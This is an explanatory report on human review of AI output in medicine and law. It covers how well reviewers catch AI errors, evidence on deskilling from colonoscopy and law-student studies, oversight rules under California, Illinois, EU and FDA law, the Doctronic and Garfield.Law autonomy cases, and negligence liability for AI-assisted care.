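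The override rate does not show whether a reviewer's changes are correct. In the first example, the reviewer changed 78 of every 1,000 AI answers (7.8%), correcting 32 errors and spoiling 46 correct answers. A reviewer who spoiled 78 correct answers and caught no errors would have the same override rate, but accuracy would be 84.2% instead of 90.6%.

Measuring r, the share of AI errors that reviewers catch, requires cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and good software produces few of them. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, a sample of 500 cases will contain only about ten errors. Planting errors is faster. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimate of r is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 54%. The test should also include some outputs known to be correct, because r does not measure how often reviewers change a correct output to a wrong one.

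The planted errors should resemble real ones and be rare enough that reviewers do not start expecting them. The results should also be split by type of error, because a single average can hide that reviewers are much worse at catching one type than another. Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers rejected 63% of the AI's false marks on large harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on harmless lumps.

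### The case for human review

A fair objection to these experiments is that most gave the person and the AI the same slides or written case. In practice, a doctor can notice that a scan belongs to another patient, that the record lists a drug the patient stopped taking, or that unusual anatomy makes the standard reading unsafe. A lawyer may know that a client would rather settle than win a point in court. Experiments that leave out such information will underestimate what people contribute. They may also count a good decision as an error, as may have happened with some of the valid alerts that clinicians in Kenya ignored.

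A reviewer also protects against failures that nobody expected. Suppose a broken data feed cuts the AI's accuracy from 92% to 70%. With o and r unchanged, the reviewer in the first example would raise it to 78.5%. This protection covers only errors that a reviewer can recognise one case at a time, and the cases that Epic's first sepsis model missed could not be recognised that way.

Sánchez hypothesizes that clinicians add knowledge of a patient's circumstances and goals. Hospitals could test this by planting a scan from the wrong patient or an outdated medication list and counting how often reviewers notice. If reviewers catch these errors well, it would make sense to give them that job explicitly, with time to speak to the patient and check the inputs, instead of asking them to second-guess every output. In the 2026 meta-analysis, human-AI combinations did better, relative to the better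 of the person or AI alone, when the two handled different parts of the task. This offers some support for dividing the work, but it does not establish that the division caused the improvement.

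## Keeping professional skill when AI does part of the work

Reviewers can correct an AI's errors only if they have the skill to recognise them. Most of the radiologists, pathologists and lawyers who check AI output today learned their work before such tools were common. Regular use of AI could weaken their skill, or prevent the next generation from acquiring it:

| Problem | How it could arise | Evidence that would show it |
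|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill (deskilling) | A professional practises a task less, or pays less attention because the software will probably catch what they miss | The same people do worse without AI than before they started using it, while similar people who never used it do not |
| Never acquiring it ("never-skilling") | A trainee works with AI from the start and misses the repetition and correction that build the skill | Trainees who learned with AI do worse without it than trainees at the same stage who learned conventionally |
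| Learning the AI's mistakes (sometimes called mis-skilling) | Someone accepts wrong output as correct and later applies the same rule alone | People working without AI start to make the errors that the AI makes |

A test of average accuracy could miss mistakes that specialists learn from AI. If a dermatologist learns from software to recognise common rashes better but also picks up its mistakes on dark skin, their average accuracy may rise while patients with dark skin get worse care. In *Ontological deskilling*, a review of the debate, Germenis (2026) distinguishes skills that fade through disuse from judgement that AI distorts.

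*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US healthcare workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey did not measure skill itself, and the best-known attempt to do so comes from colonoscopy.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using computer-aided detection in colonoscopy. The system switched on or off according to the date, so doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before this change with those from the three months after it. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to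 it.

The 19 endoscopists (doctors who perform colonoscopies) had each done more than 2,000 procedures and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. After it was introduced, the figure for colonoscopies done without AI was 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma or cancer were 31% lower.

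The centres differed a great deal, as the published counts show:

| Centre | Unaided detection before AI | Unaided detection after AI | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −1 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −4 |

Detection fell at all four centres, but without Centre 3 the overall fall would be from 24.7% to 20.2%, which could be due to chance. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, regression to the mean. A centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three, with or without AI.

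### Did the doctors change, or the patients?

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. If the extra patients had less urgent problems, they may have had fewer adenomas.

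The adjustment for age and sex only partly solves this problem. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas on average, but they were also slightly younger. For 37% of all patients, the researchers did not know why a doctor had ordered the colonoscopy.

Less careful doctors and healthier patients would both lower unaided detection, but they predict different results elsewhere:

| Measure | If the doctors became less careful | If the later patients had fewer adenomas | Result |
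|---|---|---|---|
| Detection with AI switched on | Holds up, if the marks make up for lapses in attention | Falls as well | 25.3%, below the earlier unaided rate |
| Advanced adenomas and cancers | Change little, because large growths are hard to miss | Probably fall as well | Advanced adenomas per procedure: 0.062 before, 0.063 after. Cancers: 6 before, 8 after |
| Detection by doctors who never used AI | Does not change | Falls as well, if their patients changed too | No such group |

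The 25.3% detection rate with AI (186 of 734 patients) is the best reason to doubt that deskilling explains the whole result. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. Added to the earlier unaided rate of 28.4%, that would give about 36%. The actual rate was 11 points lower, so whatever reduced detection in the second period also affected procedures with AI. A change in patients easily explains this, but deskilling explains it only if the doctors searched less carefully even with the software on. That is possible, since an earlier experiment found that endoscopists' eyes moved less when they used AI.

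Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently, suggesting that some earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the unaided group had also been using AI and had become worse at working without it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that knowing whether this could have happened would require checking each trial's design.

The figures for advanced adenomas are some evidence of deskilling, because a healthier group of patients should have had fewer of them. But these growths were rare, and the data are compatible with either an increase or a decrease of about half. Zhou also notes that the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent examining the bowel, so there is no direct evidence that they searched less carefully.

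The study therefore gives good reason to test for deskilling, but it is a poor basis for estimating how large the effect is. If the doctors did change, a loss of attention is more plausible than a loss of knowledge, because three months seems too short for people with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. A loss of attention might also be easier to reverse.

### Japan and Norway

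Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years. The centre put AI in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. As cases accumulated, they compared each group of doctors' detection rate with its expected rate. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the centre introduced AI improved over time, even in the rooms without it. Those who had started below 25% did not clearly improve without AI, but they did not get worse.

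This result is evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill. It does not rule out a small loss, because all the doctors used AI and three years of ordinary experience could have hidden it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but points out that some of the researchers had developed the software, and that the study left out beginners.

A steady detection rate can also hide a change in what doctors notice. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that doctors in the Japanese study found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggest that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. The researchers answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that there were few cancers, 31 without AI and 16 with it. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across,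 so marks on the screen would be unlikely to make a doctor miss one. Unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely explanation, though only a randomised comparison could confirm that.

The most useful newer study took the software away again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

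| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the beginning. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The software hadn't helped them, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors took part for about two years, long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

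Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, which asked different questions. The Polish doctors kept alternating between days with AI and days without it, while the last phase of the Norwegian study began after doctors had stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would explain why the two results differ, but so would a change in the Polish patients.

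Budzyń and colleagues called for randomised crossover trials, which randomly assign each doctor to work first with AI or first without it. In the Norwegian study, everyone went through the phases in the same order, so it was not a randomised crossover trial. A trial would also need a group that never used AI, to separate the effect of the software from changes that would have happened anyway.

Even if using AI makes doctors less careful when they work without it, patients may still benefit overall. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans health system. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities after they received AI, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 facilities without it. The study did not measure how well doctors performed with the software switched off. An accompanying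 editorial warned that AI could be a crutch for trainees and hide their weaknesses until it was removed.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of never-skilling, in which people who train with AI fail to acquire the skill themselves. It found that endoscopists who had trained with AI had better results in later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. But the study included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented people could have produced the difference.

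### The Minnesota experiment with law students

In law, the best evidence comes from a randomised experiment by Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz at the University of Minnesota. About 100 second- and third-year students spent three hours on an unfamiliar topic, the conditions that can bind later owners of goods. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the four tasks:

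1. **Synthesis (75 minutes).** Students wrote a memo explaining the legal rule in five sources. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other half worked without AI.
2. **Comprehension (10 minutes).** Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions without AI, the sources or their memo.
3. **Application (60 minutes).** Everyone wrote a second memo applying the rule to new facts. They could consult their first memo but not AI.
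4. **Revision (20 minutes).** Everyone used Gemini to improve the second memo.

Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that students who used AI for their first memo wrote better second memos without it than students who started without AI. The researchers had expected them to do worse. The first memos written with AI were 50% to 70% better and were finished sooner, and the students who used it showed no loss of comprehension on multiple-choice questions.

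Schwarcz explains the result in the American Arbitration Association's podcast interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* Among students whose first memos were equally good, early use of AI made no difference to the second memo. He concludes that AI helped students understand the law and that this understanding carried over. The instructions may also have helped, because they required students to read the sources, check Gemini's summary against them and ask follow-up questions.

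A simpler explanation for at least part of the gain is that students had their first memo beside them when they wrote the second, so those who had used AI were working from better notes. That would also make the advantage disappear among students with equally good first memos. The closed-book questions, a cleaner test of what students had learned, showed neither harm nor a comparable gain.

A reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) suspected that the students without AI had too little time to absorb the material. One of the researchers replied that the sources totaled less than 5,000 words and that these students used an average of 69 of their 75 minutes, which he takes as a sign that the limit was reasonable. It could equally mean that many students were short of time, and the researchers do not know how long anyone spent reading.

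### Why the strongest drafts got worse

In the last task, students with weak drafts often improved them with AI, while many of those with strong drafts made them slightly worse. AI can fill the obvious gaps in a weak memo. In a strong memo, the student has often chosen a word because the law requires it, and an AI revision can replace it with one that reads well but means something else. Schwarcz speculates that students at the end of a three-hour session were too tired and hurried to notice such changes.

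Part of the pattern may be statistical. A memo that scores very highly the first time may have had a generous grader, so it will tend to score lower the second time even if its quality hasn't changed. Very low scores will likewise tend to rise. No group revised its memos without AI, so the experiment cannot show how much of the decline the software caused.

In an earlier experiment with law exams, *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) found a similar difference between strong and weak students. The effect of GPT-4 depended heavily on how good a student was to begin with, and the weakest gained the most. In Schwarcz's later trial with newer tools, strong students gained as well. He therefore thinks the decline in Minnesota had more to do with late, hurried revision than with a weak model. He advises using AI on small, well-defined parts of a task and avoiding it when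 tired or short of time.

These findings do not show how years of using AI affect skill. The experiment tested students' understanding of one area of law in a single afternoon. They had already spent at least a year learning to read cases, and could not lose that skill in three hours with Gemini. Researchers would have to test lawyers repeatedly over several years to detect deskilling, and would need students who had never learned to read cases without AI to detect never-skilling. Schwarcz says there is still no data on long-term skill, and he bans AI in his first-year classes.

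### When the routine work disappears

Junior lawyers and doctors learn partly by doing work that their seniors no longer need to practise. Software can now take over most of the reading in a document review, as it did in the Redgrave comparison. Much of that reading is tedious, but it gives new lawyers practice at deciding which facts in an email matter to a case.

Pedersen and colleagues cite research suggesting that colonoscopy trainees need about 325 procedures in men and 539 in women to reach an adequate detection rate. If trainees needed 325 unaided procedures but used AI in three-quarters of their procedures, they would have to do 1,300 in total. This assumes that procedures with AI teach nothing about searching without it, which is probably too pessimistic. But a hospital that counts only total procedures will not notice how little unaided practice its trainees get.

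Hiring figures would show only part of the problem, because a law firm could recruit as many juniors as before and have them spend their days correcting AI drafts. A more useful measure would be how often each junior researches a question or writes a first draft alone, and how well they do it.

Employers may have little reason to collect such records. Schwarcz says that many law firms do not care about their lawyers' long-term development, though he admits this view is cynical. Unaided practice takes time that clients may refuse to pay for, and if a junior lawyer leaves after three years, another employer gets most of the benefit.

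Hospitals face the same conflict, but must also consider patients' interests. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving AI to trainees first, because it helps them most. That is better for today's patients, since the less experienced doctors found polyps in about 8 more patients in every 100 with the software on. The editorial on the Veterans study questions whether trainees should have AI at all. Staff at Banner Health, a US health system, scrutinise every AI tool before trainees can use it, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026).

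### Measures to preserve skill

Siddique suggests that endoscopists should set aside time to practise with AI off, but the Polish study is a reason not to expect too much from this. Its doctors worked without AI in 47% of their procedures after the software arrived, yet their unaided detection still fell. If the fall was due to deskilling, frequent work without AI did not prevent it. There is a hint in the Norwegian results that longer breaks might work better, but patients would lose the benefit of AI during them.

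Periodic testing can at least show whether clinicians are losing skill. Ordinary case records are a poor test because doctors tend to ask AI for more help with hard cases. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that clinicians who rely heavily on AI may seem to do worse simply because their cases were harder, so it proposes testing clinicians without AI on matched or comparable cases.

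It is difficult to test individual doctors on their own patients, because each doctor usually sees too few to distinguish a decline in skill from chance. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% would require about 820 colonoscopies in each period. The Polish doctors averaged 42 before AI was introduced and 34 afterwards. Tests using recorded videos, slides or scans are more efficient, because the examiner knows the answers in advance and can include a high proportion of abnormal cases. They should include the kinds of case that the AI gets wrong, to show whether doctors have picked up the same mistakes.

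Professionals who attempt a task before seeing the AI's answer keep practising their skill without disadvantaging the patient. This suits work such as reading a scan or listing possible diagnoses, which they can finish before the software's answer appears. The dermatology experiment showed that people can still abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's. It is also not always the best way to learn something new, since the Minnesota students who used AI from the start did at least as well later. A reasonable compromise is to teach the basic skill without AI and then let people use AI to learn unfamiliar material, which is roughly what Schwarcz recommends for law schools.

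Simulation is the safest way to practise for an outage or a rare emergency. An instructor can switch the software off halfway through a case, or make it give a wrong answer, without putting anyone at risk. None of these studies tested whether such exercises preserve skill in real work. Feedback probably matters as much as the exercise, because a trainee who misses an adenoma can't learn from the mistake without finding out about it.

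### Which skills can safely lapse?

Professions have always dropped skills they no longer needed. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, remembers worrying that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. The technology improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery, he told Tanner (2026) in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*

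For skills that people need only when the software is down, a rough calculation supports him. Suppose that an endoscopist finds adenomas in 36% of patients with AI, 28% without it, and 22% without it after losing the skill. If AI is unavailable for 10 of every 1,000 patients, the lost skill will lead to less than one extra missed diagnosis. Practising without AI on 100 of those 1,000 patients would lead to about eight extra missed diagnoses, even if it preserved the skill completely. Practice on recordings would avoid most of that harm.

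Being able to work without AI matters more when the work cannot wait. A hospital can postpone a routine colonoscopy until the AI system is working again, but not the reading of a stroke patient's scan. One failure can also affect a whole hospital at once, and there may be nobody to help who has recently worked without AI. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told the conference that Tanner covered: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

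A stronger objection is that specialists need their skill every day to check the tool. A surgeon who never does open abdominal surgery still operates and sees the result, but a radiologist who can no longer read a scan unaided cannot tell when the software has misread one. In the earlier example of an AI that is right in 92% of cases, accuracy after review would fall from 90.6% to 89.0% if fading skill halved the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects, from 40% to 20%.

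A skill can lapse safely only if nobody relies on it to catch the AI's mistakes. A hospital or law firm needs enough people who can still do the work without AI so that they can check a regular sample of its output and teach newcomers, but not every employee needs to keep every skill.

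## When the law requires a human decision and when AI may act alone

The law sometimes limits which work a hospital or law firm can leave to AI. Some laws require a professional to make the decision. Others require only that a person can overrule the software, or that the patient or client knows it is being used. A few arrangements let AI act alone under certain conditions.

| What the law demands | Example | Operative words |
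|---|---|---|
| A professional decides | California, on insurers that refuse care as medically unnecessary | Software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on that ground |
| A professional decides | Illinois, on AI in therapy | AI may not "make independent therapeutic decisions" |
| A person can override the AI | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers can "disregard, override or reverse the output" |
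| The patient or client knows | EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | Users of some systems "shall inform the natural persons" |
| AI acts alone under conditions | Utah's agreement with the company Doctronic | Renewals only for drugs "already been prescribed by a licensed provider" |

California's law took effect in January 2025. Insurers can still use software to process requests, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional can refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person has to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. The law sets no minimum time for this, so a regulator may struggle to tell whether the reviewer considered the case carefully or just signed the decision.

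In August 2025, Illinois restricted the use of AI in therapy. A licensed therapist can use AI for paperwork but must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The AI cannot hold a therapeutic conversation with a client, even if a therapist reads the transcript later.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design each one so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists the abilities an overseer needs, including understanding the system's limits, interpreting its output, staying aware of automation bias, overriding the output and stopping the system.

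The oversight measures listed in Article 14 of the EU AI Act don't require a person to approve each output. The Act does require this for remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 alone would therefore let a medical system act without approval of each output, as long as someone could monitor it and step in.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This addresses the lack of authority and support that makes review ineffective in many hospitals. The organisations must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Neither article sets a minimum share of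 errors that overseers must catch.

### Which medical and judicial uses are high-risk

An AI medical device is generally high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves are not high-risk, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs.

Other uses are high-risk because the Act lists them in Annex III. They include emergency patient triage, as well as risk assessment and pricing for health insurance, according to the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Triage software that also qualifies as a medical device must satisfy both the AI Act and device law, as Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains.

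Under the European Commission's *Essential Services*, the AI Act's high-risk category for insurance excludes software that manages health insurance claims, even if it checks whether a claim is valid. In California, a health professional would have to make many of the decisions to refuse such claims. European data-protection law may still limit fully automated decisions, and the AI Act classifies as high-risk any software that decides who qualifies for public healthcare benefits.

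For courts, the Act's high-risk category covers AI that helps judges research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* includes among its high-risk examples software that drafts judgments or selects precedents by analysing the facts. Transcribing hearings and building a chronology from the evidence are outside the category. The chronology exemption looks generous, because a judge who relies on a timeline may not notice an event it omits. A lawyer's own research or drafting tool is also outside the category, because it assists a client's case and not the judge.

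### The new dates

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products.

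A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model, so a hospital could buy an older product after 2028 without the new protections. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The duties for medical devices may be reduced before they take effect. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because other EU product law gives equal protection. These include the developer's duty to design for oversight (Article 14), but not the hospital's duties (Article 26). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says a separate revision of device law could make the device rules the primary framework. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027 (Council of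 the EU, 2026).

The duty in Article 26(11) to inform people covers only the uses listed in Annex III. A hospital would have to tell patients that triage software had helped to rank them, but this rule would not require it to tell a patient that an AI medical device had read their scan.

Since 2025, California has required clinics to disclose when generative AI wrote a message about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional read and reviewed it first. This exception serves the patient poorly if the professional only skims the draft, because the patient may then get neither a careful review nor a disclosure.

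### How the FDA treats decision support

In the United States, a law passed in 2016 exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device. The software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision, not a patient's.
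- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation, and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

Software that looks for cancer on mammograms is therefore a device, even if a radiologist checks every scan. A program that compares a patient's record with published guidelines and shows the relevant passages may be exempt.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of several options counted as a device. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and it meets the other conditions.

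The exemption requires that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but it doesn't require them to do so. Professionals who do review it can still be misled, as some physicians in the dermatology experiment were by citations that seemed supportive.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the agency proposes to judge risk by how strongly the software directs the user or acts by itself, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Under this approach, a chatbot that suggests questions for a doctor to ask would carry less risk than one that changes a dose.

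The paper does not change any rules. The FDA (2026) took comments until 19 October. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, urged the agency to keep its current methods.

### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina and decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist. A clinic can act on the result without an eye doctor reading the images.

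Sánchez reports that the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in its pivotal trial of 900 people with diabetes. If 100 of every 1,000 people screened had the disease, the system would find about 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 people who didn't have the disease, so about half of all referrals would be correct.

A specialist can correct the false alarms, but nobody reviews the images of the 13 people the system wrongly clears. Their main protection is a later screening, which is reasonable for a disease that usually develops over years. The same sensitivity would be much harder to accept in a test for stroke.

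The system's maker has said it accepts responsibility for diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. The clinic is still responsible for using the system on suitable patients, taking adequate photographs and making sure patients who test positive see a specialist.

### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

US law normally limits prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah waived its requirements for Doctronic under a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial of new technology. The FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

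The pilot began in January 2026 and covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug, change the treatment or renew controlled substances, and it passes uncertain cases to a clinician. Physician review decreases in stages:

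1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. After that, the AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor reviewing every case.

These numbers come from Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Medical Economics (2026) instead reports that doctors review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. That would be considerably safer than reviewing 250 across all 192 drugs, which would include only one or two renewals for the average drug.

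Even 250 decisions without a serious error would leave a lot of doubt. By the usual rule of thumb, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 divided by 250, or 1.2%. After all 1,250 patients, that limit would fall to about 0.24%, but by then 1,000 of them would have received their prescriptions before any doctor checked them.

In the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, including about 65 that a doctor would disagree with but that would go to the pharmacy without prior review. Pharmacists can still refer any renewal to a Doctronic doctor, according to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefit company.

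The 91% figure measures agreement, not accuracy. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they may sometimes have accepted a poor recommendation or rejected a good one. The state has started an independent review.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the reported disagreements between its AI and doctors as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

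Doctors have objected to how the state runs the pilot. The five-member board that oversees it consists of AI specialists and includes no doctors, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). In March, 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the pilot because of the risk of side effects and drug interactions. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the licensing board to press for continued physician oversight. In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, but Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon.

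Another dispute is about what information the AI needs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should require access to the health record kept by the patient's usual provider. It compares the AI with ordinary practice, where clinicians also renew prescriptions with incomplete information. The comparison is fair, but a doctor who knows the patient may remember something the available records omit.

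During the first phase, a Doctronic doctor's name appears on each prescription, according to Drug Topics (2026). Responsibility is less clear once renewals are issued without a doctor's approval. According to *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Doctronic has malpractice insurance, and Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI said Utah was considering shared liability.

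### Garfield.Law

Garfield.Law is an English firm that uses AI to recover small unpaid debts. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised it in 2025, and in 2026 it won a case at trial, as Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reports. The client, a freelance human resources consultant, recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees. Garfield prepared the witness statements, disclosure documents and trial bundles, according to Bar & Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*. One win is very weak evidence of the quality of its work, because the client may have had a strong case.

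Garfield is less autonomous than the phrase "AI law firm" suggests. When the SRA authorised the firm, it said the system would need the client's approval for each step and would not propose case law. The ban on proposing case law removes the main opportunity to invent authorities. The client's approval is a weaker safeguard, because a client can correct the facts in a witness statement but may not notice that it omits something the law requires.

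The SRA holds the firm's named solicitors accountable for the system's output, and the firm must carry professional insurance. Other firms are trying similar models. Lawfairy, a "technology-only" firm, completed its first consumer case, helping a Swiss national get a UK visa (Rose, 2026, *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*).

### Should review remain mandatory once AI is better?

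The argument against mandatory review is that it delays care without making it safer once the AI is more accurate than the reviewer. The lung-pathology trial gives this some support, since pathologists using the model were less accurate than the model alone. In Utah's first phase, every patient has to wait for a doctor, even though the doctors accept most of the AI's recommendations. The wait could harm a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets.

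But the AI has to be better at the real task, with the information it will have in practice. Doctronic's results do not establish this, because they do not show who was right when the AI and the doctor disagreed. Perrone reports that some experts, including Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, accept the idea of AI prescribing but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors.

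Supporters of mandatory review also value it for reasons other than accuracy. A patient whose insurer refuses treatment needs an explanation, a way to appeal to someone who can change the decision, and a person or organisation accountable for it. An insurer could provide all of these after an automated refusal, but many patients would never appeal, and those who did might go without treatment while they waited. This is a good reason for California to require professional review before a refusal.

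Appeals are much less useful for prescription renewals, where a wrongful approval may be more dangerous than a refusal. A patient who receives the drug they asked for has no reason to complain until it causes harm. When AI renews prescriptions alone, a sample of its approvals therefore needs regular checks, even if every refused patient can speak to a doctor.

Accountability is a weak reason for mandatory review if the reviewer cannot review properly. A critic quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". Article 26 of the Act is better than a rule that requires only a signature, because overseers must have competence, authority and support. It would be stronger if hospitals also had to test how many of the AI's errors their overseers catch.

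## Who is liable when AI-assisted care harms a patient

Oversight rules are meant to work before anything goes wrong. Once an error has injured a patient, a court may have to decide who pays, and it usually does so under the law of negligence. The patient has to prove four things:

1. **Duty.** The defendant owed the patient reasonable care.
2. **Breach.** The defendant fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful professional would have done in the same circumstances.
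3. **Causation.** The breach led to the injury.
4. **Harm.** The patient suffered an injury that the law compensates.

In the United States, a jury commonly decides whether there was a breach, after hearing from experts hired by each side. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case.

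### One missed brain bleed, three defendants

Suppose a man comes to an emergency room with a severe headache, and his CT scan shows a small bleed in the brain. The hospital's AI flags it. The radiologist looks at the marked area, decides it is harmless and reports a normal scan. The man goes home, the bleed grows, and he suffers permanent brain damage.

His claim against the radiologist is the most straightforward. A radiologist who reads a scan owes the patient a duty of care even if they never meet. To prove a breach, the man needs an expert to testify that a reasonably careful radiologist would have reported the bleed. The AI's flag helps him because it recorded at the time where the bleed was. It does not prove a breach, since careful radiologists also dismiss many false flags.

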